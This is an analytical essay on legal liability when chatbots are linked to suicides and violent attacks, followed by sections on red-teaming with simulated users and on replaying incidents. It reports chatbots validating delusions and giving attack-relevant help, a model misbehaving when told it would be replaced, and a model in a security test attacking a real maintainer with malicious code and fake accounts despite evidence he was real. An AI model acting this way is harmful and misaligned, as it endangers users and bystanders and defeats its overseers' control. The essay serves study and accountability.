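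OpenAI's evidence supports its case on causation, but it also supports the parents' case on foreseeability. Adam told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts, so the company's product had received the information that OpenAI now relies on. Each of the 100 or more referrals also suggests that the system had detected a risk.

The rule that a defendant must take the victim as found helps the Raines only in part. If OpenAI wrongfully pushed Adam towards suicide, it cannot avoid liability by showing that a more robust teenager would have ignored the messages. It can still argue that he would have died anyway, because the rule concerns how much harm a defendant must pay for, and the family must separately prove that OpenAI caused his death.

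American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability. Exceptions include cases in which the defendant's wrong caused the mental illness that led to the suicide, or the defendant had a special duty of care, as psychiatric hospitals do. The first exception is harder to apply if the person was already ill before the defendant's wrong. On the second, the California Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised. A company could use that ruling against a claim that its chatbot failed to save someone, but it is less useful against a claim that the chatbot made things worse.

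A court can find that one person caused another's suicide even when the victim had a long history of suicidal intent. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter in the death of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. Both were teenagers, and Roy had attempted suicide before and had planned his death. The trial judge based the conviction on the moment when Roy broke off his attempt in fear and Carter told him to resume it, rather than on her weeks of earlier encouragement. The evidence for this moment came mainly from a message Carter later sent to a friend. In effect, the judge measured Carter's influence against Roy's state of mind just after he had stopped, so Roy's earlier intention mattered much less.

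Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on the companion app Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that his mental health declined only after he began using the app, that the chatbot asked whether he had a plan for suicide, and that in their last exchange it urged him to "come home" to it. If she was right about his earlier health, the company would have had a weaker prior-disposition defence than OpenAI has in *Raine*. But like other relatives, she may not have known about every earlier problem.

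### When the user attacks someone else

The rule that a defendant must take victims as it finds them does little to help people suing over an attack, because the vulnerable person is the user, and the plaintiff is a stranger or a relative of someone the user killed. These claims depend much more on whether the company should have foreseen the attack.

Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University in April 2025. PBS reports that he has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (Joshi, 2026) alleges that Ikner premeditated an attack that would bring him national attention. It also alleges that ChatGPT inflamed his delusions, helped convince him that violence can be necessary for change, and gave him a feeling of support that "emboldened him to move forward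 and cement a plan".

Both allegations could be true if a vague wish became a plan during the conversations. To show that, Joshi needs evidence of the order of events. She says that Ikner used ChatGPT for several months but gives few dates, so it is hard to tell whether his interest in mass shootings came before the alleged encouragement. She quotes long replies about news coverage of shootings, the busiest times at the student union, and the likely public reaction to a shooting on the campus. These replies answered Ikner's questions and would be enablement if he already had a plan. But she mostly paraphrases the alleged encouragement, and she acknowledges that ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist.

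OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesman saying that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" that were widely available online, and that it did not encourage harmful activity. This defense compares ChatGPT to web search, but a web page does not receive months of messages from the same reader about loneliness, suicide, guns and school shootings. Joshi argues that anyone who had read all of Ikner's messages would have concluded he was planning to hurt people.

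That conclusion is easier to reach after the attack, since very few people who ask about guns or past shootings go on to kill anyone. OpenAI makes a similar point in its September 2026 motion to dismiss. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. This argument would be weaker, and Joshi's case stronger, if Ikner had made his plan obvious. In July another plaintiff, Askins (2026), who was wounded in the attack, described it as "carefully planned" with ChatGPT's "sycophantic assistance". That description gives up much of the argument that ChatGPT induced the attack, but it may support a claim that the planning was visible.

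OpenAI could also argue that a gunman's deliberate crime is a superseding cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of case law, limits that defence. A crime does not end the defendant's responsibility if the danger that someone would commit it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The defence would therefore depend on whether OpenAI was careless about that danger.

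Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had told him he was not crazy and had supported his beliefs that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. Soelberg's history of mental health crises makes it more plausible that he would have become delusional without a chatbot, but even then he might not have come to see his mother as the enemy. The conversations he had posted online did not show him discussing a plan to kill her, so the estate's case would have to connect the delusion with the killing.

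Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina suit from November 2026. ChatGPT allegedly fuelled a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. If the claim about her delusions is true, this would be inducement followed by enablement. To test that claim, a court would need to know what she believed about her husband before she consulted ChatGPT, and whether any of those beliefs were accurate.

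### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

The strongest evidence that a company knew of a user's interest in violence comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch reporting, says OpenAI banned her for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed alerting the police and decided against it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for that decision.

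The ban is evidence that she had been interested in violence for at least eight months before she attacked. That makes it harder to argue that later conversations created the interest, though earlier ones may have contributed to it. But the same fact is central to a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference, which depends on what Canadian police would have done with it.

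Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told the court in December that it does not have the special duty of a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". California's leading case on that duty, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Even for a human therapist, the rule would not easily apply to someone who describes a shooting without naming a place or a victim.

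The company also defended the chatbot's replies, telling the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals count against the idea that ChatGPT simply went along with her, but they don't show how often it helped. They may also help the plaintiffs argue that the harm was foreseeable, because each refusal was a sign that something was wrong. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts a magazine report, based partly on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT called a weapon accessory she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements. If the report is accurate, the praise was encouragement and the later advice was closer to enablement.

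OpenAI added that Van Rootselaar disliked its newer safeguards, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If she found the same help elsewhere, the attack is less likely to have depended on ChatGPT's later replies. But her plan to switch suggests that the safeguards had blocked something she wanted.

### Aiding and abetting

A person can aid a crime that someone else has already decided to commit, so the perpetrator's predisposition does not defeat an accomplice claim. The obstacle for prosecutors is proving the helper's intent. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a person who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if they consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something to bring it about.

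Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry into the university shooting in April 2026. He has said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. But a person who gave the same answers without guessing what they were for would lack the necessary intent, so even if ChatGPT is treated as a person, prosecutors would need more than the text of its replies. Fortune (2026) reports that they subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crime. Those documents could show what people at the company knew about the risk, but knowing that some users will commit crimes is very different from wanting a particular user to commit one.

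Civil accomplice claims usually depend on knowledge rather than a wish for the crime to succeed. The victims and families in the Tumbler Ridge suits accuse OpenAI of both negligence and aiding and abetting. OpenAI will probably cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by hosting and recommending the group's posts. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had treated the group's material like everyone else's.

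Chatbot plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT wrote its replies for one user, whereas Twitter passed on what other people had written. ChatGPT therefore took part more directly, but that is weaker evidence of what any human at the company knew. In Tumbler Ridge, some employees did know about the account, but they banned it, which is hard to describe as willing participation.

### The free-speech defence

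The First Amendment protects even speech that approves of violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. Few chatbot conversations would meet that standard. Most take place days or months before the harm, and a company could argue that nobody directed the words at any crime.

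Courts do not treat all harmful words as advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed families to sue the publisher of a murder manual that a hired killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI makes no such concession, and a general assistant has many lawful uses.

The Minnesota Supreme Court separated encouragement from enablement more sharply in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of the state's law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, because they punished protected speech, but it allowed the state to punish assisting suicide, even with words alone. Under this approach, a reply that supplies the means could be easier to punish than one that supplies the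 motive, even though inducement is usually considered worse than enablement. The Massachusetts court in *Carter* gave encouragement less protection, holding that the First Amendment did not shield words that pressured a vulnerable person into an immediate suicide.

Two Californian cases suggest that how personal the words were may matter. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach its roving disc jockey, and a teenager racing to do so forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state's Supreme Court held the station liable because the teenagers' recklessness was a foreseeable result of the contest, and it rejected a free-speech defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court dismissed a suit over a young man who had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier for a general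 audience and had not urged anyone to act at that moment. A chatbot's reply to a particular user in crisis is closer to the live contest than to Osbourne's songs, although the station had deliberately set up its race.

Character Technologies raised a free speech defense in *Garcia*, based partly on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The same dispute has arisen in Joshi's case, where she argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts treat such claims as being about a product's design, such as its failure to end a dangerous conversation, they may never have to decide how much protection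 the individual replies deserve.

### Findings, and claims that may proceed

When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge usually assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. Conway let most of Garcia's claims, including negligence and product liability, proceed on that basis. The parties, along with several other families, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Companies also settle to avoid legal costs, publicity and the risk of an adverse precedent, so the settlement is not evidence that the chatbot caused it.

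A still narrower ruling came in September 2026, when a federal judge returned Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Altman to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The judge decided which court should hear the consumer-protection claims without ruling on their merits. The state has since asked for an order banning ChatGPT for minors and requiring outside safeguards on new models, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier also wants a law that would impose fines and payments to victims when a company's chatbot plays a role in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

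In the Tumbler Ridge suits, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI could not keep the shooter's conversations entirely secret. CP24 reports that she allowed redactions of guidance on weapons and explosives, and that she called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a central issue. She did not decide whether those responses caused harm. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and the release should help outsiders check both sides' accounts.

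A criminal court may be the next to hear tested evidence about a user's earlier intentions. WTXL reports that Ikner's trial has been moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, partly because his lawyers are still examining his mental state. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence. The jury will have to decide what Ikner did and intended, but it can convict him of premeditated murder without deciding whether ChatGPT helped him form the plan.

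## Red-teaming with simulated users and replaying incidents

Courts examine a chatbot's conduct only after someone has been harmed, but developers and safety institutes can examine it beforehand by *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour from a model. In ordinary red-teaming, the tester plays someone who already wants the harm. Often a *simulated user* plays this role. This is a language model or script that acts as a person with a set history and disposition. The tester tries many ways of asking for help and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model helped.

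That rate measures enablement but can't measure inducement, because the user wants the harm from the first message. Police would have the same problem if they approached only active drug dealers to test whether their methods corrupted people who weren't already dealing. Measuring inducement requires simulated users who start without the intent and can acquire it during the conversation. Several published tests start with a user who lacks the intent, but in most of them the user's later messages don't depend on what the model writes.

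### Tests that begin before the intent

Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, tested eight models on 16 conversations scripted by a clinician, each with 12 user messages. In the first three messages, the user is lonely, curious or anxious. A delusion appears in the next three and strengthens in the three after that. In the last three, the user proposes to act on it, for instance by hurting themselves or someone else. Each story has an explicit version, in which the user states the harmful intent openly, and an implicit one, in which the user hides it behind plausible requests.

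A language model scored the replies. They averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it), and 0.69 on a similar scale for complying with harmful requests. The models suggested outside help in only 37% of the turns that called for it, and did worse on all three measures when the user's intent was implicit. They also suggested help less often in stories about damaging property or harming others than in stories about suicide. Harmful compliance varied widely between models, averaging 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

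These scores cover encouragement and enablement. Scoring for delusions starts at the fourth message and scoring for harm at the seventh, so a model that proposed something dangerous while the user was only lonely would have lost no points for it. The scripted user also becomes delusional at the fourth message whatever the model has written, so the model's replies can't calm the user or make them worse.

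*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* has the same gap on a much larger scale. The study built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. Four models produced 157,054 replies across these scenarios. Each scenario opens with one or two ordinary messages and then follows a clinical model of how the condition develops. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, and a smaller model judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

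Homicide was among the worst categories. Excluding neutral replies, the judge rated 55% of replies in homicide scenarios as making the situation worse, compared with 34% for suicide and 23% for depression. Even GPT-5, the best of the four models, improved the situation in 76% of replies at the first stage of distress, compared with 93% at the fourth. This pattern is worrying for inducement because users in the first stage are the furthest from acting. But the researchers did not score replies to the ordinary opening messages. The judge also read a description of each scenario that included its harmful outcome, which may have made the replies look worse.

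A simulated user could instead respond to what the model writes. Hua's *AI induced psychosis* (2025) describes a test called Spiral-Bench, in which a language model plays a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. If the role calls for ranting, however, the ranting is weak evidence about the model under test.

### How the earlier conversation changes the result

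Most of these conversations are far shorter than those in the reported cases. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how much length matters. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant that moved from philosophical speculation to Lee's conviction that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the chatbot's side as each model's own earlier replies. Each model answered the same 12 worrying messages at every length, and human coders rated the answers from 0 to 3.

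GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the whole conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had lower risk scores and intervened more as the history grew. A test that starts a fresh conversation can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. But the team collected only one answer for nearly every combination, and all the histories came from a single story.

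The coding scheme used by Nicholls and colleagues helps separate the chatbot's roles because it scores accepting the user's delusion, adding new delusional content, and advising the user how to act on it separately. Accepting a delusion is close to encouragement, and advice on acting is close to enablement. Adding content the user never supplied is the closest of the three to inducement, although a new belief is not yet a new intention to hurt someone. GPT-4o scored 2.13 for accepting delusions and 1.44 for adding to them, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2.49 and 2.08.

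*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises this study for testing only five models and for using a less controlled, adaptive script. The complaint about control is fair if the aim is to rank models, because a fixed script gives every model the same user. But a user with fixed lines can't be talked into anything, so a test of inducement has to give up some control.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real people's conversations instead. The researchers took 589 conversation histories, each up to 20 messages long, from chat logs volunteered by 18 people, and asked newer models to write the chatbot's next reply to each. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, and one version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. Length mattered here too. After a user had voiced suicidal thoughts, replies failed to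 discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. The researchers chose these histories because they contained the behaviours of interest, so they include few users who were still unaffected.

### A grid for telling the two apart

The following design is an illustration, not a published test. Three versions of Paul, who all believe their business partner has cheated them, each talk to three different assistants.

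| Paul's intent at the start | Tested model | Search-like baseline | Careful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: he is angry and can't sleep | Does he form an intention to burn the van? | How often does he form one anyway? | Does his anger subside? |
| Wavering: he has bought petrol and given it away | Does he make up his mind, and which way? | Which way does he drift on his own? | How often does he drop the idea? |
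| Settled: he has petrol and a date | How much help does he get? | How much could he have looked up? | Does he get no help, and does he reconsider? |

The search-like baseline returns information without approving or suggesting anything. The choice of baseline matters here as it does in a lawsuit, so the grid includes two. Testers would run each combination hundreds of times and score three things:

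- who first proposes the harmful act
- how far Paul's intent changes between the start and the end, on a scale that the simulated Paul fills in privately
- how much usable help the assistant gives

Each score makes up for a weakness in the others. If Paul says "I could burn his van" without meaning it, he has proposed the act first, but the change in his intent would show whether the model talked him into it. If Paul grows more dangerous by himself, any model would appear responsible unless testers subtract the change that occurs with the baseline. Paul's instructions should describe his character and situation but not the outcome.

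Parts of this design already exist. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, gave nine synthetic personas the same 12-turn conversation under three policies. One policy brought the user back to reality at intervals, one gave the model a single safety instruction, and one did not intervene. *AI Psychosis* (2026) scores how much delusion-related language the user produces as a conversation goes on. Adjusting the AI's replies to the user's current score substantially reduced the growth in that language.

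Now suppose the grid produces these results for two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled users it helps | 40% | 5% |
| Users with no intent whom it moves to form one | 1% | 6% |

An attack success rate uses only the top row, so by that measure B is eight times safer than A. But suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users are already settled on doing harm. A helps 400 of them and leads 990 of the other users to intend harm, while B helps 50 and leads 5,940. Compared with A, B helps 350 fewer settled users but leads 4,950 more people to intend harm.

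The number of harms would differ from these figures, because many people who form an intention never act on it, and many settled people would act without help. B is still the more dangerous model unless helping one settled user causes more than 14 times as much harm as moving one undisposed user. That could be true of a weapon only an expert can build, because missing knowledge is the main obstacle, but it is much less likely for burning a van.

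Whether B is worse also depends on the mix of users. If helping one person counts the same as moving one person, B is worse whenever fewer than 12.5% of users are settled, which must be true of any general assistant. B would be better for a service whose users were mostly determined criminals.

Measuring small rates also takes many conversations. About 200 with each model would usually be enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 6%. But if nobody's intent changes in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be 1%. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations to have a good chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000. With 100 million users, even that rate would mean 10,000 people.

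### Whether simulated users respond as people do

The 1% and 6% would depend on the language model playing Paul as well as on the model under test. An actor model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will form intentions too easily, and one that keeps too rigidly to its assigned role may never form any. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a language model can authentically reproduce a user in crisis or stay coherent through a long decline. The actor model can also form an intention without having to carry it out, whereas the real Paul has to buy petrol, drive to the yard and risk prison, and may lose his nerve at any point.

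This problem should distort comparisons between models less than the rates themselves. If the actor is twice as suggestible as a real person, that may be true with both A and B, and B will still come out worse. The comparison could still be wrong, because the actor might respond strongly to a style of argument that has little effect on real people.

Testers could check their actors against experiments on people. For example, they could put simulated adults through the same conversations in which Hackenburg and colleagues' AI asked British adults to sign a petition. An actor that signed every time would be unfit for the grid. A realistic result would support using the actor for small decisions, but would do much less to support using it for violence, where there are no human results to compare it with.

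Scoring has a similar weakness. A language model marks the replies in most of these tests, and Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which such judges overrated replies and missed failures that human experts caught. People would therefore need to read a good sample of the conversations, especially those in which the judge found no failures.

### When testers press the model

Red-teaming also raises the entrapment question about the model itself. The tester plays the undercover officer, and the model's misconduct may come from its own tendencies or from the tester's pressure. Google DeepMind's automated audit, Gram, gave Gemini models simulated jobs with chances to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios when the auditor was observing them and in up to 8% when the auditor was red-teaming.

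The formula for the probability of necessity gives a rough division of the blame between the pressure and the model. If the misconduct rate is 8% with pressure and would be 2–3% without it, then 63% to 75% of the misconduct under pressure would not have happened without it, assuming the pressure never prevented any. The model's own tendency accounts for the rest. Testers can check this figure by running the same model through the same scenario repeatedly, with and without the pressure, which nobody could do with a human suspect.

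Even a scenario without a red-teamer may contain pressure. In one of Gram's scenarios, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. The model misbehaved in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after a sentence about wiping it was removed. The original result is still fair under Yaffe's version of the subjective test, which depends on what a person would do on occasions that might come up in the ordinary course of things. Companies replace models all the time, and documents about it could easily reach a model at work, so the developer needs to fix a tendency to misbehave in that situation.

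Misconduct that appears only under extreme pressure is weaker evidence of how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use, but a developer can't ignore it as a court might. The entrapment defence protects people from punishment they don't deserve, whereas testers are looking for faults to repair. Some real users will press as hard as the red-teamers did, so the developer needs separate misconduct rates for ordinary and hostile users.

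In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue against relying on the easier method of asking a model what it would do. They distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do if it tries) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model to choose an action. An agent at work has to find the relevant facts among emails, files and chat messages, and it acts through tools instead of picking an option. They argue that a model's answers to the short description are therefore unlikely to predict its behavior as an agent, though they call their evidence preliminary.

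### What to preserve after an incident

After a real person is harmed, investigators need the conversation and records from before it. Several kinds of record disappear quickly unless someone secures them.

| What to preserve | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Searches, purchases, diaries and messages to friends from before the first use | Whether the person already had the intention |
| The same records from between conversations | What the person did on their own initiative |
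| All chat logs, including those with other assistants | Who introduced each part of the plan, and how the other side responded |
| The exact model version, its hidden instructions, settings and stored memories | What system a replay would have to reproduce |
| Safety flags, warnings and account reviews | What the company could have known |

The earliest records are often the most useful, as the dated purchase of a crossbow was in Jaswant Singh Chail's case. They are also the records the chatbot company is least likely to have. A family that wants to know what happened should therefore keep phones, computers and notebooks as well as the chatbot account.

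Logs need to be complete because a short excerpt can make either side look like the instigator. Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three in which its models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

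A model's name doesn't identify the version. Nicholls and colleagues tested the GPT-4o of May 2024, which differed from the much more flattering update that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Unless the company keeps a working copy of the version the person used, nobody can replay the conversation properly. Keeping everybody's conversations indefinitely would be a serious invasion of privacy, so a duty to preserve the relevant conversations makes more sense once a company learns of a particular death or attack.

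### Marking the turning points

Once the logs are in order, investigators can break the plan into parts: the grievance, the idea of doing harm, the target, the method, the date, and the first step outside the conversation. They record when each part first appeared, who introduced it, and what the other side wrote next. In the conversation where the chatbot talked Paul into the fire, Paul introduced the grievance, and the chatbot introduced the target and the method. Recording the parts separately avoids the trouble judges had in the Poehlman and Cromitie cases when deciding who first raised the crime.

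The user's next message is often the most informative one. Users may refuse, change the subject, joke, ask a question, agree, or add a detail. If a user drops the idea and the chatbot brings it back, that is evidence of inducement. If a user expresses doubt and the chatbot removes it, the chatbot has at least encouraged them. If a user supplies the next three steps without being asked, they had probably thought the plan through further than the chatbot had.

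Coders who know that a fire followed will tend to see warning signs throughout the log, so at least two people should code it independently without knowing what happened afterwards. Mixed in with that log should be conversations with other angry users who harmed nobody. If half of those conversations contain the same "turning points", the turning points explain very little about the fire.

### Replaying the model's side

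A replay re-runs a recorded conversation or scenario with one element changed, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The investigators of Paul's fire could stop the log just before the chatbot suggested burning the van and have the same model continue 100 times. If it suggests the fire in 60 runs, the fault was common enough for the developer to have found it, but if it does so in only one, Paul received a rare response. They could then remove the chatbot's earlier remark that the partner was a thief and see whether the suggestion becomes rarer.

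The most detailed published replay concerns a model's attack on strangers and involved no chatbot user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several of them a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

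During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were "personas" belonging to the exercise. It may have continued only because it believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator producing all the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they stopped at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer.

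After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Evidence that corrected the model's answers didn't change its conduct, so a mistaken belief about the target can't be the whole explanation. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn about this kind of gap between a model's answers and its actions.

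Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning". It gave more invalid arguments than the other models for treating the maintainer as simulated, and every invalid argument they found, from any model, favoured carrying on. This interpretation is less certain than the replay results because it relies on what models write about their own reasons. The researchers also lacked details of the training that might have produced the habit.

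They then built 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did. Their reasons for holding back differed, as people's do in police stings. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its record is weaker evidence of a safe disposition.

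### Where a replay can go wrong

A model may notice that it is being tested, much as a suspect may recognise an undercover officer. In 89% of the AISI runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

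A replay may also fail to reproduce the original system. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies in the logs, most of which were also by GPT-4o. The gap is partly because the researchers had picked stretches of conversation where the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt will usually be less extreme. Moore and colleagues add that their replay lacked the original app's hidden instructions and stored memories, and may have used a different version of the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares consumer apps with the developer interfaces (APIs) that researchers normally use, for a similar reason.

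The gap can mislead anyone judging whether a newer model is safer. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is 71 percentage points lower than the rate in the original logs, but only 35 points lower than GPT-4o's under the same test conditions. Investigators should therefore re-run the old model alongside any replacement, instead of comparing the replacement with the original logs.

### The person cannot be re-run

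The main limit of a replay, even with a perfect copy of the original system, is that the log doesn't show how the user would have responded to different replies. Suppose investigators replay Paul's conversation with a careful assistant, which answers his first angry message by asking what happened and whether he has slept. Paul's next message in the log no longer fits, because he was replying to a chatbot that had called his partner a thief. Nobody knows what he would have written instead, either at that point or in the rest of the conversation.

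Researchers have two ways around this, and each has a limitation. *DelusionEval* returns to the real log before each of the user's messages instead of carrying new replies forward, so it tests many single replies but not how the conversation would have continued after a different one. The alternative is to let a simulated user continue from the changed reply, as the clinically validated audit of mental health conversations did. The outcome then depends on how well a language model can imitate Paul, and a simulated user built from his logs would be imitating a man whom the original chatbot had already influenced.

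The AISI investigators did not face this problem, because they wanted to explain the model's own decision. They could rerun the model from the point of that decision with different information and see what it did. In a case like Paul's, the decision that matters is the person's. A replay can estimate how often the chatbot would have suggested the fire and whether another model would have done so, but it can't show how often Paul would have lit it.

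If Paul is alive, investigators can ask him what he would have done without the chatbot. His answer is useful, particularly if he had plans he never wrote down, but he may not know, and blaming the chatbot could help him in court.
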